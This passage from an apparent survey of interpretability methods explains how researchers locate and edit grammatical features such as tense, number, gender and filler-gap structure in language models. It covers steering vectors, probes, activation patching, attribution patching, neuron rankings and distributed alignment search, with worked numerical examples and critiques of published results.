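Editing the prompt worked only in the repetition task, and only when the edit covered every verb token. When the task was to turn "It was snowing." into the present, no edit to the prompt stopped the model from doing so, but a single edit at the generated "It" produced "It was snowing." The experiments used three examples per task and two target tenses, which is enough to suggest where to steer but not to show how often steering there would work.

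Later work supports the general point that the choice of tokens matters. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, used directions from a sparse autoencoder to compare methods that could each steer only a fixed share of the tokens. Their first method steers the tokens whose activations extend least in the desired direction. The second also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens fell short, and steers more often while that average is high. For targets such as less toxic text, these two methods changed the output more than other ways of choosing the same number of tokens, and kept it more fluent.

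Neither rule would reliably find the word before a verb, where the tense should be changed, because both depend on the text so far rather than on what comes next. Schiffman, by contrast, edited number only when a form of "be" was a likely next word.

### Topic shift

Steering for tense often changed what the sentence was about. Klerings and colleagues measured this by comparing steered and unsteered outputs with BERTScore, which uses another model's activations to estimate how similar two texts are. Among successful edits, the average score was 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for rewriting.

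Some of this shift naturally results from changing one word early in a sentence. If the model begins with "I am" instead of "The sun", the rest of the text will differ, and nothing in a free prompt brings it back to the sun. In the few-shot tasks, the examples keep the model to a given sentence.

But one of the published examples is hard to explain this way. When asked for a random sentence, Llama wrote "The sun is shining brightly in the sky." That sentence is already in the present tense, but steering Llama towards the present produced a sentence about a 25-year-old man at a university in the United States instead, so the "present" vector must have affected more than tense.

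The training sentences may be part of the reason. Sentences from the corpus and from GPT-4o probably differ in topic and style, and GPT-4o supplied a larger share of the examples for rare combinations than for common ones. If the mixture differed between tenses, the averages would partly reflect differences in topic and style, as in the experiment by Xenos and colleagues. Klerings and colleagues balanced the number of training sentences per value, but that did not balance their topics. Vectors from minimal pairs, such as "She drives her car" and "She drove her car", would be a good test of this explanation.

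### Scoring the text with probes

Klerings and colleagues used probes, rather than a direct check of the verbs, to classify the tense and aspect of each steered output. They fed the output back into the same model without steering and applied the probes to the new activations. On test sentences, the best probes had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 1.00 for tense and 0.98 for aspect.

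This is safer than probing the edited activation, where an edit could produce the intended label without affecting the text, because the edit can influence the score only through the words the model writes. However, the probes were trained on sentences with a single verb, while a steered model may write a sentence with several. One output for "present" combines "I am" with "has been", so it contains both the simple and the perfect aspect, but the probe can give it only one label.

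A probe can also respond to the overall meaning of a sentence instead of its verb. The paper's examples of steering towards the future include "I'm going to the store to buy some milk." The errand may be in the future, but the verb is in the present progressive. Words like "yesterday" or a date could similarly mislead a probe, since they usually occur with a particular tense. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) treats the year as the variable that a model uses to determine the tense.

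The probes also do not measure changes in meaning. In the repetition task, steering turned "He has thought about this." into "He had not thought about anything else." This changed the tense to past and kept the perfect aspect, so correct probes would count the steering as both effective and selective, even though it also added a negation and changed the object. A parser could check the verb form more directly than a probe, but detecting the added "not" requires comparing the steered sentence with the original.

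## Swapping activations and ranking neurons

Probes and class averages give a direction at a layer and position that someone has already chosen. Activation patching finds the layer and position by trial, copying an activation from one sentence of a minimal pair into the model's run on the other and measuring how much the model's preference between the two verb forms changes. *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* lists other names for this operation, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis.

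### One swap, step by step

Take "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators".

1. Run the model on the singular opening and save its activations.
2. Run it on the plural opening and record the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Suppose this is −3, so the model prefers "are".
3. Run the plural opening again, but at one layer and position put in the activation saved in step 1. The model computes everything after that point from the new activation.
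4. Record the logit difference again. If it is now 1, the swap had an effect of 4, and the model prefers "is".

Arora and colleagues score edits with the log odds-ratio, which equals the change in the logit difference. Counting how often the model's preferred verb flips would miss a large effect that stops just short of a flip. Measuring only the log-probability of "is" would not distinguish a swap that favors "is" from one that makes both verbs more likely.

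The two sentences need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

### A grid over layers and positions

Repeating the swap at every layer and position gives a grid of effects. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, made one for Gemma 2B, a Google model with 18 layers, using pairs from CausalGym such as:

- The executive that embarrassed the manager **has**
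- The executives that embarrassed the manager **have**

In the early layers, swapping the activation at the noun changed the verb. In the middle layers, swaps at "that" and "embarrassed" also had some effect. From about layer 13 on, the effect came from swaps at "manager", the last word.

Two corners of such a grid must show the full effect, because swapping the noun's vector before the first layer amounts to changing the word in the input, and swapping the last word's vector after the final layer replaces the whole prediction. The rest of the grid shows how the information gets from the noun to the last word. In Gemma, most of this transfer happened in the attention step of layer 13, which is a more precise location than the range of layers 3 to 8 that Lasri and colleagues gave for BERT.

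As with erasure, a cell with no effect is harder to interpret, because other words may also carry the subject's number.

### Where, but not in which direction

A swap replaces every component of a vector. The activations at "author" and "authors" differ in grammatical number, but they also come from two different tokens, with their own frequencies and typical neighbours. A large effect therefore shows that something in the vector influences the verb, but not which direction is responsible. Distributed alignment search instead learns a direction and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along it.

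Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, took a different approach. They changed a word in the text and averaged the resulting changes in the activations over many sentences, so that whatever is peculiar to one word tends to cancel. They worked with real Spanish sentences, where changing a noun means changing other words as well:

- El programador talentoso escribió el código.
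- La programadora talentosa escribió el código.

Both mean "The talented programmer wrote the code", with a male programmer in the first and a female one in the second. An algorithm swaps the noun for its counterpart, then uses the sentence's grammatical structure to find the articles, adjectives and verbs that must change with it. A native speaker judged 73% of a sample of 100 generated sentences correct. The effect of gender on the activation h is then

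average over sentences of [ h(masculine version) − h(feminine version) ].

For gender, Amini and colleagues used only nouns for people and animals. "Puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so changing the gender would require a different noun, and the resulting difference would mix gender with meaning. Such nouns violate the condition statisticians call positivity, which here requires that every value of the feature be possible for every noun. The restriction to people and animals left about 1,200 examples for gender in the main part of the larger corpus, only 203 of them feminine, compared with over 21,000 for number.

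The alternative is to take the difference in means over unpaired sentences. At the nouns in multilingual BERT, the cosine similarity between this estimate and the paired one was 0.96 for number but only 0.80 for gender. This may be because most nouns occur in both singular and plural, while masculine and feminine nouns tend to appear in different contexts.

To test both estimates as edits, Amini and colleagues hid a word from a multilingual RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and added the average difference to the activation at the blank. They then compared the predictions with those for the sentence that actually had the other gender or number. The table shows what percentage of the original gap between the two sets of predictions each edit closed.

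| Hidden word | Gender, paired | Gender, unpaired | Number, paired | Number, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner | 86 | 78 | 70 | 72 |
| Adjective | 61 | 55 | 56 | 60 |
| Noun | 59 | 54 | 56 | 59 |

Pairing helped a little for gender and not at all for number. These differences were small compared with the variation between sentences. With or without pairing, one fixed vector had more than half the effect of rewriting the sentence.

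Amini and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the differences within the same pairs. The first component was almost identical to the average difference, with a cosine of about 0.99, but in BERT and RoBERTa it accounted for only about 20% of the variance. So when a noun's number or gender changes, roughly four fifths of the change in its activations lies outside this shared direction, and a whole-vector swap transfers that part too. In a Spanish GPT-2, the first one or two components accounted for more than half of the variance.

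Probes that predicted a noun's gender from a summary of the whole sentence were more than 90% accurate on the original sentences, but only about 60% accurate once the test included swapped ones. They had probably relied on context. For instance, a sentence about giving birth usually has a feminine subject, but the algorithm also produces one with "el hombre" (the man).

### Swapping one neuron at a time

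Activation patching also works on parts of a vector, down to a single neuron. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) tried this with GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They used 300 sentence openings for each of six structures, in which the verb either directly followed the subject or was separated from it by adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause.

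For a singular subject, write y = p(are)/p(is). The total effect of changing the subject's number in the text is

y(plural subject) / y(singular subject) − 1.

The indirect effect of a neuron has the same form, but the text stays singular and only that neuron takes the value it would have had with a plural subject:

y(singular subject, one neuron swapped) / y(singular subject) − 1.

A log odds-ratio of 3.4 corresponds to an effect of about 29 on this scale. When the verb directly followed the subject, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000. These totals are averages of ratios, so a few sentences with very confident predictions can dominate them.

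Finlayson and colleagues averaged the indirect effects of the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer of GPT-2 and found two patterns. When the verb came right after the subject, the effects kept growing towards the last layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns. The researchers conclude that both models use two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

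There may be a simpler explanation. If the verb directly follows the noun, the model predicts the verb from the noun's position, so neurons there can affect the prediction up to the last layer. If another word intervenes, attention has to carry the noun's number to a later position, after which neurons at the noun no longer matter. This would explain why their effect falls to zero. It would also explain why XLNet showed only the second pattern, since XLNet uses a separate position to predict each word, so the subject is never at the position where the verb is predicted. Finlayson and colleagues instead attribute XLNet's result to its training on many different word orders.

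In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest neurons had smaller effects and the peaks spread over more layers. Linguistically similar structures shared more of their top neurons, most clearly in layer 21 of the 24 layers in GPT-2 Medium, though the researchers picked the layer that best matched their expectations.

### From an attention head to a neuron

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that results like these show which layers matter for agreement but not how the model produces it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà explained more of this process in Gemma 2B by tracing grammatical number from one component to the next.

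An attention step has several heads, each computing its own weighted mix of the tokens. Patching the heads' outputs one by one at the last word showed that head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect. Two heads in layer 17 also mattered, though one of them pushed the model towards the wrong verb. The main head spreads its attention over the whole opening rather than focusing mainly on the subject, which would make sense if the middle layers have already added the subject's number to the activations of other words.

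The MLP in the same layer receives the head's output. It first computes a longer intermediate vector, which has about 16,000 neurons in Gemma 2B. One of them, neuron 2069, contributed far more than the rest to the choice of verb. The head's output makes this neuron positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. A positive value raises the logits of words like "are" and "were", and a negative value raises those of "is", "has" and "was".

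For Spanish, the researchers used pairs in which the article and an embedded verb change along with the noun:

- El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante **era**
- Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante **eran**

The same head was the most important in English and Spanish. The researchers took the first principal component of its outputs on 50 English examples and added this direction to its output on Spanish sentences. This changed the preferred verb from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Predicted words other than verbs stayed mostly the same.

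The edit was strong because the added vector was as long as the head's entire output, and therefore at least as large as any grammatical number signal already in that output. But the sentence still had a singular article, noun and embedded verb, so an edit in one place overrode several cues. The study covers one model and two fairly similar languages.

### Attribution patching

Testing every MLP neuron in Gemma 2B would take nearly 300,000 runs for each token position in each sentence pair. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every neuron's effect at once. Nanda describes it in *Attribution Patching* as a linear approximation to activation patching.

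Write M(a) for the logit difference as a function of one activation a, and a′ for the activation that would replace it. The true effect and its estimate are

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ g · (a′ − a),

where g is the gradient of M at a, which gives the change in M per unit of change in each entry. The dot product is a sum over entries, so every neuron gets its own estimate. One run on each sentence provides a and a′, and a single backward pass provides g for all components, as *AtP* (2024) explains.

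The estimate is exact only if M changes in a straight line between a and a′. Suppose a is a single number, M(a) = 4a − a², and the swap takes a from 0 to 2. M rises from 0 to 4, but the slope at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8, twice the true change. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated effects were also roughly twice the true ones in practice, and that the correlation between them was weak (R² = 0.27).

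Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the swap rather than to the patched component itself. They add the next term of the Taylor series:

½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a),

where H contains the second derivatives of M. In the example, the second derivative is −2, so the term is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4, which corrects the estimate from 8 to 4. Computing this term costs about three times as much as a backward pass. Applying the correction in five small steps instead of one reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. The size of the term relative to the first estimate also indicates which components need checking.

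*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the fact that many of attribution patching's errors on a given sentence have the same sign. The method patches a small sample of neurons exactly and adds the sample's median error to all the other estimates. On three tasks, including subject–verb agreement, this gave 17% to 26% less error in Gemma-2-9B than using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates exactly.

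### Ranking neurons with and without a probe

Patching scores a neuron by its effect on the output, while an older approach ranks neurons by how well they reveal a grammatical feature. This ranking assumes that the feature at least roughly aligns with individual coordinates. If the direction for grammatical number were spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, the top 1% of neurons would carry 1% of it, and setting them to zero would hardly change the activation's value along that direction.

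The usual ranking goes by the size of a linear probe's weights. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed a simpler one called Probeless. It takes the average activation q(z) for each value z of the feature and scores neuron i by

rᵢ = Σ |q(z)ᵢ − q(z′)ᵢ|,

summed over all pairs of values. For a feature with two values, this is the size of the neuron's entry in the difference in means.

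Probe weights and Probeless can rank neurons differently. In the earlier example, the two neurons have activations s + n and n, where s is grammatical number and n is how common the noun is. The best probe has weights (1, −1), which are equal in size, so it ranks both neurons equally. The class averages differ only in the first neuron, so Probeless gives the second a score of zero.

Antverg and Belinkov compared these rankings with a third, which repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves a classifier that assumes Gaussian distributions. They used multilingual BERT, nine languages and 13 features. The standard test trains a probe on only the top-ranked neurons and measures its accuracy, but that accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking. In some cases the Gaussian probe did better with its own ranking reversed than the linear probe did with its own ranking in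 the normal order.

They therefore also tested whether the model uses the neurons. Setting neurons to zero was uninformative. In layer 2, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 without any effect on the output, and zeroing many more produced mostly stray punctuation. What worked was to shift the top neurons towards the average for another value:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + αᵢ (q(z′)ᵢ − q(z)ᵢ),

with αᵢ largest for the neurons ranked highest. They counted an edit as successful if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the feature, such as "made" for "makes". The table shows success rates in layer 12 at the point where adding neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

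| Feature | Probe weights | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for probing with few neurons but usually the worst for editing. Probeless was mediocre for probing but needed the fewest neurons to change the output. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it.

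The editing test favours Probeless, however. The test moves each neuron in proportion to the difference in class averages, and Probeless picks the neurons where this difference is largest, so it gets the biggest edit for a given number of neurons. Some of its advantage may come from the size of the edit rather than from a better choice of neurons. The conclusion about encoded and used information is safer, because it also rests on the comparison between the other two rankings.

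### Neurons for 67 grammatical phenomena

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues ranked neurons in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, 2026). They used BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. For each set, they took the absolute values of the activations at the last token in every layer, then used a t-test to find the 1% of residual-stream neurons whose values differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

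As with the probes for grammaticality, the contrast is between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, not singular and plural ones, so the method is meant to identify neurons that respond to the error. If a set contains as many singular as plural sentences, a neuron that encodes only grammatical number will not stand out. Because the method ignores signs, it also misses a neuron whose activation is 3 for grammatical sentences and −3 for ungrammatical ones.

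The selection was stable, as lists based on two halves of the same set shared 63% to 95% of their neurons, against 1% expected by chance. To find out whether the models use these neurons, the researchers disabled them and measured how much less often the models gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a new pair. The table shows the average drop in percentage points.

| Edit | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
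|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of neurons set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% set to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the selected neurons matter, but the gap is much smaller in the other two. In the last row, the extra damage from random neurons probably comes from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, because in the other models the average value is so close to zero that the edit is nearly the same as before. The models also differ widely. When the selected 1% were set to zero, Gemma-3-4B lost 20.91 points, but DeepSeek-7B lost only 0.76.

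The table shows the main result, which is the average percentage of neurons that two lists shared. English figures are averages over the seven models, and the others are for Gemma only. BLiMP covers three kinds of agreement: subject–verb, determiner–noun ("this author", "these authors") and anaphor ("the author praised herself"). The Russian and Chinese sets have their own kinds. In Chinese, for instance, a numeral and a noun need a classifier between them that suits the noun.

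| Kind of agreement | Same kind | Other agreement | Other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| English determiner–noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| English subject–verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| English anaphor | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |
| Russian anaphor | 45.9 | 26.3 | 16.6 |
| Russian noun phrase | 39.3 | 26.3 | 19.2 |
| Russian subject–predicate | 21.4 | 22.3 | 15.6 |
| Chinese anaphor, number | 31.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
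| Chinese classifier–noun | 10.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Chinese anaphor, gender | 8.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In English, different kinds of agreement share two to three times as many neurons with each other as with the rest of grammar. The pattern is weaker in Russian. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' figures hardly support their claim that it also holds in Chinese. Chinese classifier agreement shares fewer neurons with other agreement than with unrelated phenomena, and fewer than expected by chance.

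A control experiment also raises doubts about the English result. The researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, leaving the grammar intact, and selected neurons that responded to the replacement. These overlapped with the agreement neurons by 13.3%. That is not far below the 15.3% overlap between neurons for anaphor agreement and those for the other kinds of agreement, and well above the overlap with neurons for other grammar. Some of the shared neurons may respond to a changed word rather than to an agreement error.

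The English and Russian lists of top neurons for agreement shared 10% of their neurons, and the English and Chinese lists shared 2%. For subject–verb agreement in 57 languages, pairs of languages with more similar grammar tended to share more neurons (a rank correlation of 0.46). Two lists of top neurons can differ a good deal even when the directions they come from are similar, so these low percentages are consistent with the English direction working on Spanish in Gemma 2B.

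*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) criticises the 2025 preprint of this study for not verifying that the neurons affect what the models do. In the published version, Kryvosheieva and colleagues disable each phenomenon's neurons. They acknowledge that they still have not tested disabling only the neurons that several kinds of agreement share.

### Neurons that respond to many things

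A short list of neurons would be useful for editing if each neuron had a single function. Niu and colleagues came close to finding such a list for English determiners in BERT. One MLP neuron stood out for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Setting the relevant neuron to zero shifted the determiners' probabilities but had only a limited effect on which one BERT rated more probable. Other neurons must carry enough of the same information to determine the outcome.

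The opposite problem is that one neuron takes part in many features. In Gemma, a single neuron was in the top 1% for 52 of the 67 English phenomena. The neurons that Probeless picked often had other uses in the model, so editing them caused errors in addition to the intended change of tense, number or gender. Superposition makes some sharing unavoidable, and a feature's direction usually involves many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such directions without relying on the neurons.

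## Learning a direction from the model's own output

Swapping activations along a single direction transfers less unrelated information than activation patching, if the direction is right. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction by making this swap on many sentence pairs and adjusting the direction until the model predicts the word that belongs to the other sentence.

### A swap along one direction

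Call the activation to be edited the base, b, and the activation at the same layer and position in the other sentence the source, s. For a direction a of length 1, the edit is

b′ = b + (a · s − a · b) a.

Take b = (3, 1), s = (−2, 4) and a = (0.8, 0.6).

1. The base's coordinate along a is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0.
2. The source's coordinate is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.6 × 4 = 0.8.
3. The base has to move by 0.8 − 3.0 = −2.2 along a.
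4. The edited activation is (3, 1) − 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.24, −0.32).

The result has the source's value, 0.8, along a and the base's value, −1.0, along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8). Replacing the whole vector would have moved the base by 5.8 units instead of 2.2.

In this edit, the source sentence determines how far the activation moves, so there is no strength to tune, as there is in steering. It also needs no midpoint, unlike a reflection. But every edit requires a second sentence, so the method suits experiments on minimal pairs better than free text.

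The formula works with a direction a from any source. Arora and colleagues use it to compare the weights of a probe, the difference in means and other candidates, changing only a. In their tests, DAS, which chooses a based on the result of the swap, produced the directions with the strongest effect.

### Training the direction

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS. At one layer and position, the one-dimensional version works like this:

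1. Start with a random direction a.
2. Run the model on the source sentence and save its activation.
3. Run the model on the base sentence, make the swap, and let the later layers finish.
4. Adjust a by gradient descent so that the source sentence's next word becomes more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with other pairs.

The loss is

L(a) = − Σ ln p′(next word of the source sentence),

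where p′ is the probability with the swap in place and the sum runs over the training pairs. If the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators", the word is "are". The pair adds 2.3 to the loss when the edited model gives "are" a probability of 0.1, and 0.7 when it gives 0.5.

The training data are matched pairs of sentences, with each sentence labelled by the word that should follow it. Arora and colleagues used 400 training examples per task and tested on 100 others. If each sentence of a pair serves in turn as the base, the same direction has to change singular verbs to plural and plural verbs to singular. To study a whole model, researchers train a separate direction for each layer and position.

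A probe is trained only on activations and their labels, while DAS passes gradients back through the model's later layers. If an activation stores grammatical number along two directions and the later layers use only one, a probe may find the other. Swapping values along the unused direction would leave the loss high, so DAS would move towards the direction the model uses.

But the loss also rewards effects that no real sentence has. It is lowest when the model is certain of "are", whereas after a real plural subject the model also gives some probability to "were", "have" and many other words. And because DAS optimises the output directly, it can to some extent learn to produce arbitrary words unrelated to the sentence's grammar. Success on the training task is therefore weaker evidence than success on kinds of sentence the direction was not trained on.

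### More than one dimension

To swap a subspace, one learns k directions a₁ to a_k, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another, and adds up the changes:

b′ = b + Σ (a_j · s − a_j · b) a_j.

Equivalently, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space, swaps the first k coordinates of the rotated vector, and rotates back. When k equals the dimension of the activation, this is ordinary activation patching.

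The rotated vector can hold several features at once. Grant and colleagues describe a version in which each variable has its own block of coordinates, and a remaining block holds activity that does not affect the behaviour under study. An intervention could then take number from one source sentence and tense from another. They describe the rotation as one case of an invertible function, which need not be linear.

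*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search for k with a learned mask, which assigns each rotated coordinate a number between 0 and 1. A coordinate with a mask value of 1 takes the source's value, one with a mask value of 0 keeps the base's, and values in between mix the two. The studies of grammar below all use a single direction because the properties they examine have two values.

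### Seven constructions with a missing object

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked" even though it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Like grammatical number, having a filler has two values and affects what comes next, though it is not a grammatical feature in the same way. The sentence can end after "liked" when there is a filler, but "I know that the man liked" has none, so the verb still needs an object.

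Many theories of grammar hold that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions involve the same mechanism. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used DAS to test whether this holds inside language models. They built minimal pairs for seven constructions:

| Construction | With a filler | Without |
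|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked **.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** |
| Direct question | Who did the man like **?** | Did the man like **him** |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** |
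| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** |

Each construction had versions with a person or a thing as the filler ("who" or "what"), and with one clause or two. The researchers trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. If the model handled each construction separately, a direction trained on six of them should have little effect on the seventh.

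They also tested the directions on two unrelated tasks. One was subject–verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. In the other, the choice between a full stop and "him" depends on whether the verb needs an object, so a full stop follows "Last night some man ran" and "him" follows "Yesterday that boy liked". This second task checks whether a direction simply makes a full stop more likely.

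In the open model Pythia-1.4B, transfer to the left-out construction was significantly higher than to either control at every position in the one-clause sentences. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results. The table shows log odds-ratios from the study's regression, using the best layer at each position. "Same kind" means the training and test fillers were both people or both things.

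| Position of the swap | Trained construction, same kind | New construction, same kind | Trained construction, other kind | New construction, other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| "the" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Noun | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Verb | 11.6 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

At the verb, the direction loses less than a tenth of its effect when moved to a new construction, but over a third when moved from sentences with people to sentences with things. The difference between people and things plays no role in standard accounts of these constructions. Part of that larger loss may come from the next words being compared, which are mostly the full stop and "him" in the versions with people, and the full stop and "it" in those with things. A direction that works partly by suppressing "him" would lose some of its effect when the word is "it".

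The original DAS paper contains a similar warning. In one experiment, a subspace perfectly controlled whether a network treated one word's meaning as included in another's, but this subspace could be broken down into parts that encoded the identities of the words. A direction can therefore control an abstract property while being made up of more specific information.

When Boguraev and colleagues trained on one construction at a time, the directions learned from some constructions transferred better than those learned from others. They expected common constructions to be good sources of transferable directions and rare ones to be good receivers. In a corpus of 16,622 sentences from the web, counts ranged from 504 relative clauses to 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalizations. The results followed the expected pattern, though only weakly for sources, and there were two notable exceptions. Relative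 clauses were poor sources, and topicalization was a poor receiver. The researchers explain both exceptions by how little these constructions resemble the others. This is plausible, but both the trend and the explanation are based on only seven constructions.

Directions learned from one-clause sentences also worked at the beginning of longer ones such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Their effect fell at "said" and recovered only near "liked". The early success was expected, because nothing up to "nurse" signals a second clause.

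### The same test during training

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, asked how much text a model needs before such a shared direction appears. They examined 19 training snapshots of a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, trained on about 100 million words chosen to resemble what an English-speaking child hears and reads by age 12. For each of the 12 layers and six positions, they trained directions on direct questions and on topicalization, then tested each direction on both constructions.

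| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

These effects are log odds-ratios measured after all 100 million words. They were about 0.8 after one million tokens and about 3 after 10 million, and rose above 8 only after about 50 million. Children show signs of understanding fillers and gaps at 18 months, so Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more language than a child does.

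The rarer construction was the better source here, contrary to the trend in Pythia. The difference disappeared in later snapshots, which had been trained on more text. Desai and Nair also point out that punctuation may confound the results, since the model always has to predict a question mark or a full stop after a filler.

### Number and gender across languages

A direction trained on English gets no training signal from Bulgarian, so transfer between languages is a demanding test. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) ran this test on fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They covered subject–verb number ("The man near the cabinet is"), pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and one filler–gap construction. Not every language appears in every test,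 since Chinese, for example, has no number agreement.

In all three tests, directions from one language changed the predicted word in others, and the effect was significantly larger than in the controls. One control kept the sentence but measured the effect on two unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car". Another applied each direction to the other two constructions. Directions worked at the noun in early layers, at the words between the noun and the last word in middle layers, and at the last word in late layers. Activation patching had shown the same pattern in Gemma 2B.

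The sentences in different languages were close translations of one another, so the directions might encode word pairs such as "is" and "è" rather than grammatical number. The researchers therefore tested number and filler–gap directions with different next words, and most of the transfer between languages remained.

Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax, at every position in all three tests. Language family predicted transfer less well. Some languages had strong transfer both to and from other languages, and these tended to have the most typical grammar for the sample. The correlation between the two was 0.59 for number, 0.85 for gender and 0.75 for filler–gap sentences.

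Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text in a language matters little for transfer. In the one model whose training data they could examine, the correlation between the amount of text and transfer was only 0.23 for number and 0.20 for filler–gap sentences, but it was 0.72 for gender, not far below the figure for typical grammar. These figures are all imprecise because each calculation used only 7 to 13 languages.

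A direction can transfer between two languages even if the model treats number differently in them. Arabic, for example, has a dual, a separate form for two of something, besides singular and plural. A direction learned from English might therefore work less well in Arabic, but DAS would show only the weaker effect, and researchers would need another method to discover the third value.

### The dormant-pathway objection

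Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a learned direction can change a model's behaviour without being the one the model normally uses. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three neurons, with activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third.

The first neuron varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal. Take a base with x = 1 and a source with x = 5, and swap along different directions:

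| Direction | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Changing either of the first two neurons alone has no effect, but changing the activations along a direction halfway between them works as well as changing the third. The first neuron has different values for the base and source inputs, and moving along the shared direction turns part of that difference into activity in the second. This sets the second neuron to 2, a value it doesn't take for any input.

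Gradient descent is likely to find such a direction. Write d for the source activation minus the base, and suppose that later layers read the feature as a weighted sum β · h. The swap changes this reading by

(a · d)(a · β).

The first factor is how far the swap moves the activation, and the second is how strongly later layers respond to a step along a. The product is largest when a lies halfway between d and β. If d and β are at right angles, swapping the whole activation has no effect on the reading, but swapping only along the halfway direction changes it by half the product of the lengths of d and β.

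The formula also applies when the pathway is not dormant. In the earlier example of two neurons with activations s + n and n, changing a noun's number gives d = (2, 0), and reading number without interference from word frequency requires β = (1, −1). Swapping both activations changes the reading by 2, but swapping only along the direction with the largest effect, about (0.92, −0.38), changes it by 2.4. DAS can therefore find a direction that exaggerates a real effect, as well as a direction that creates a new effect.

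Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the order of the two names to make this prediction, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn a direction for name order in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after the same layer.

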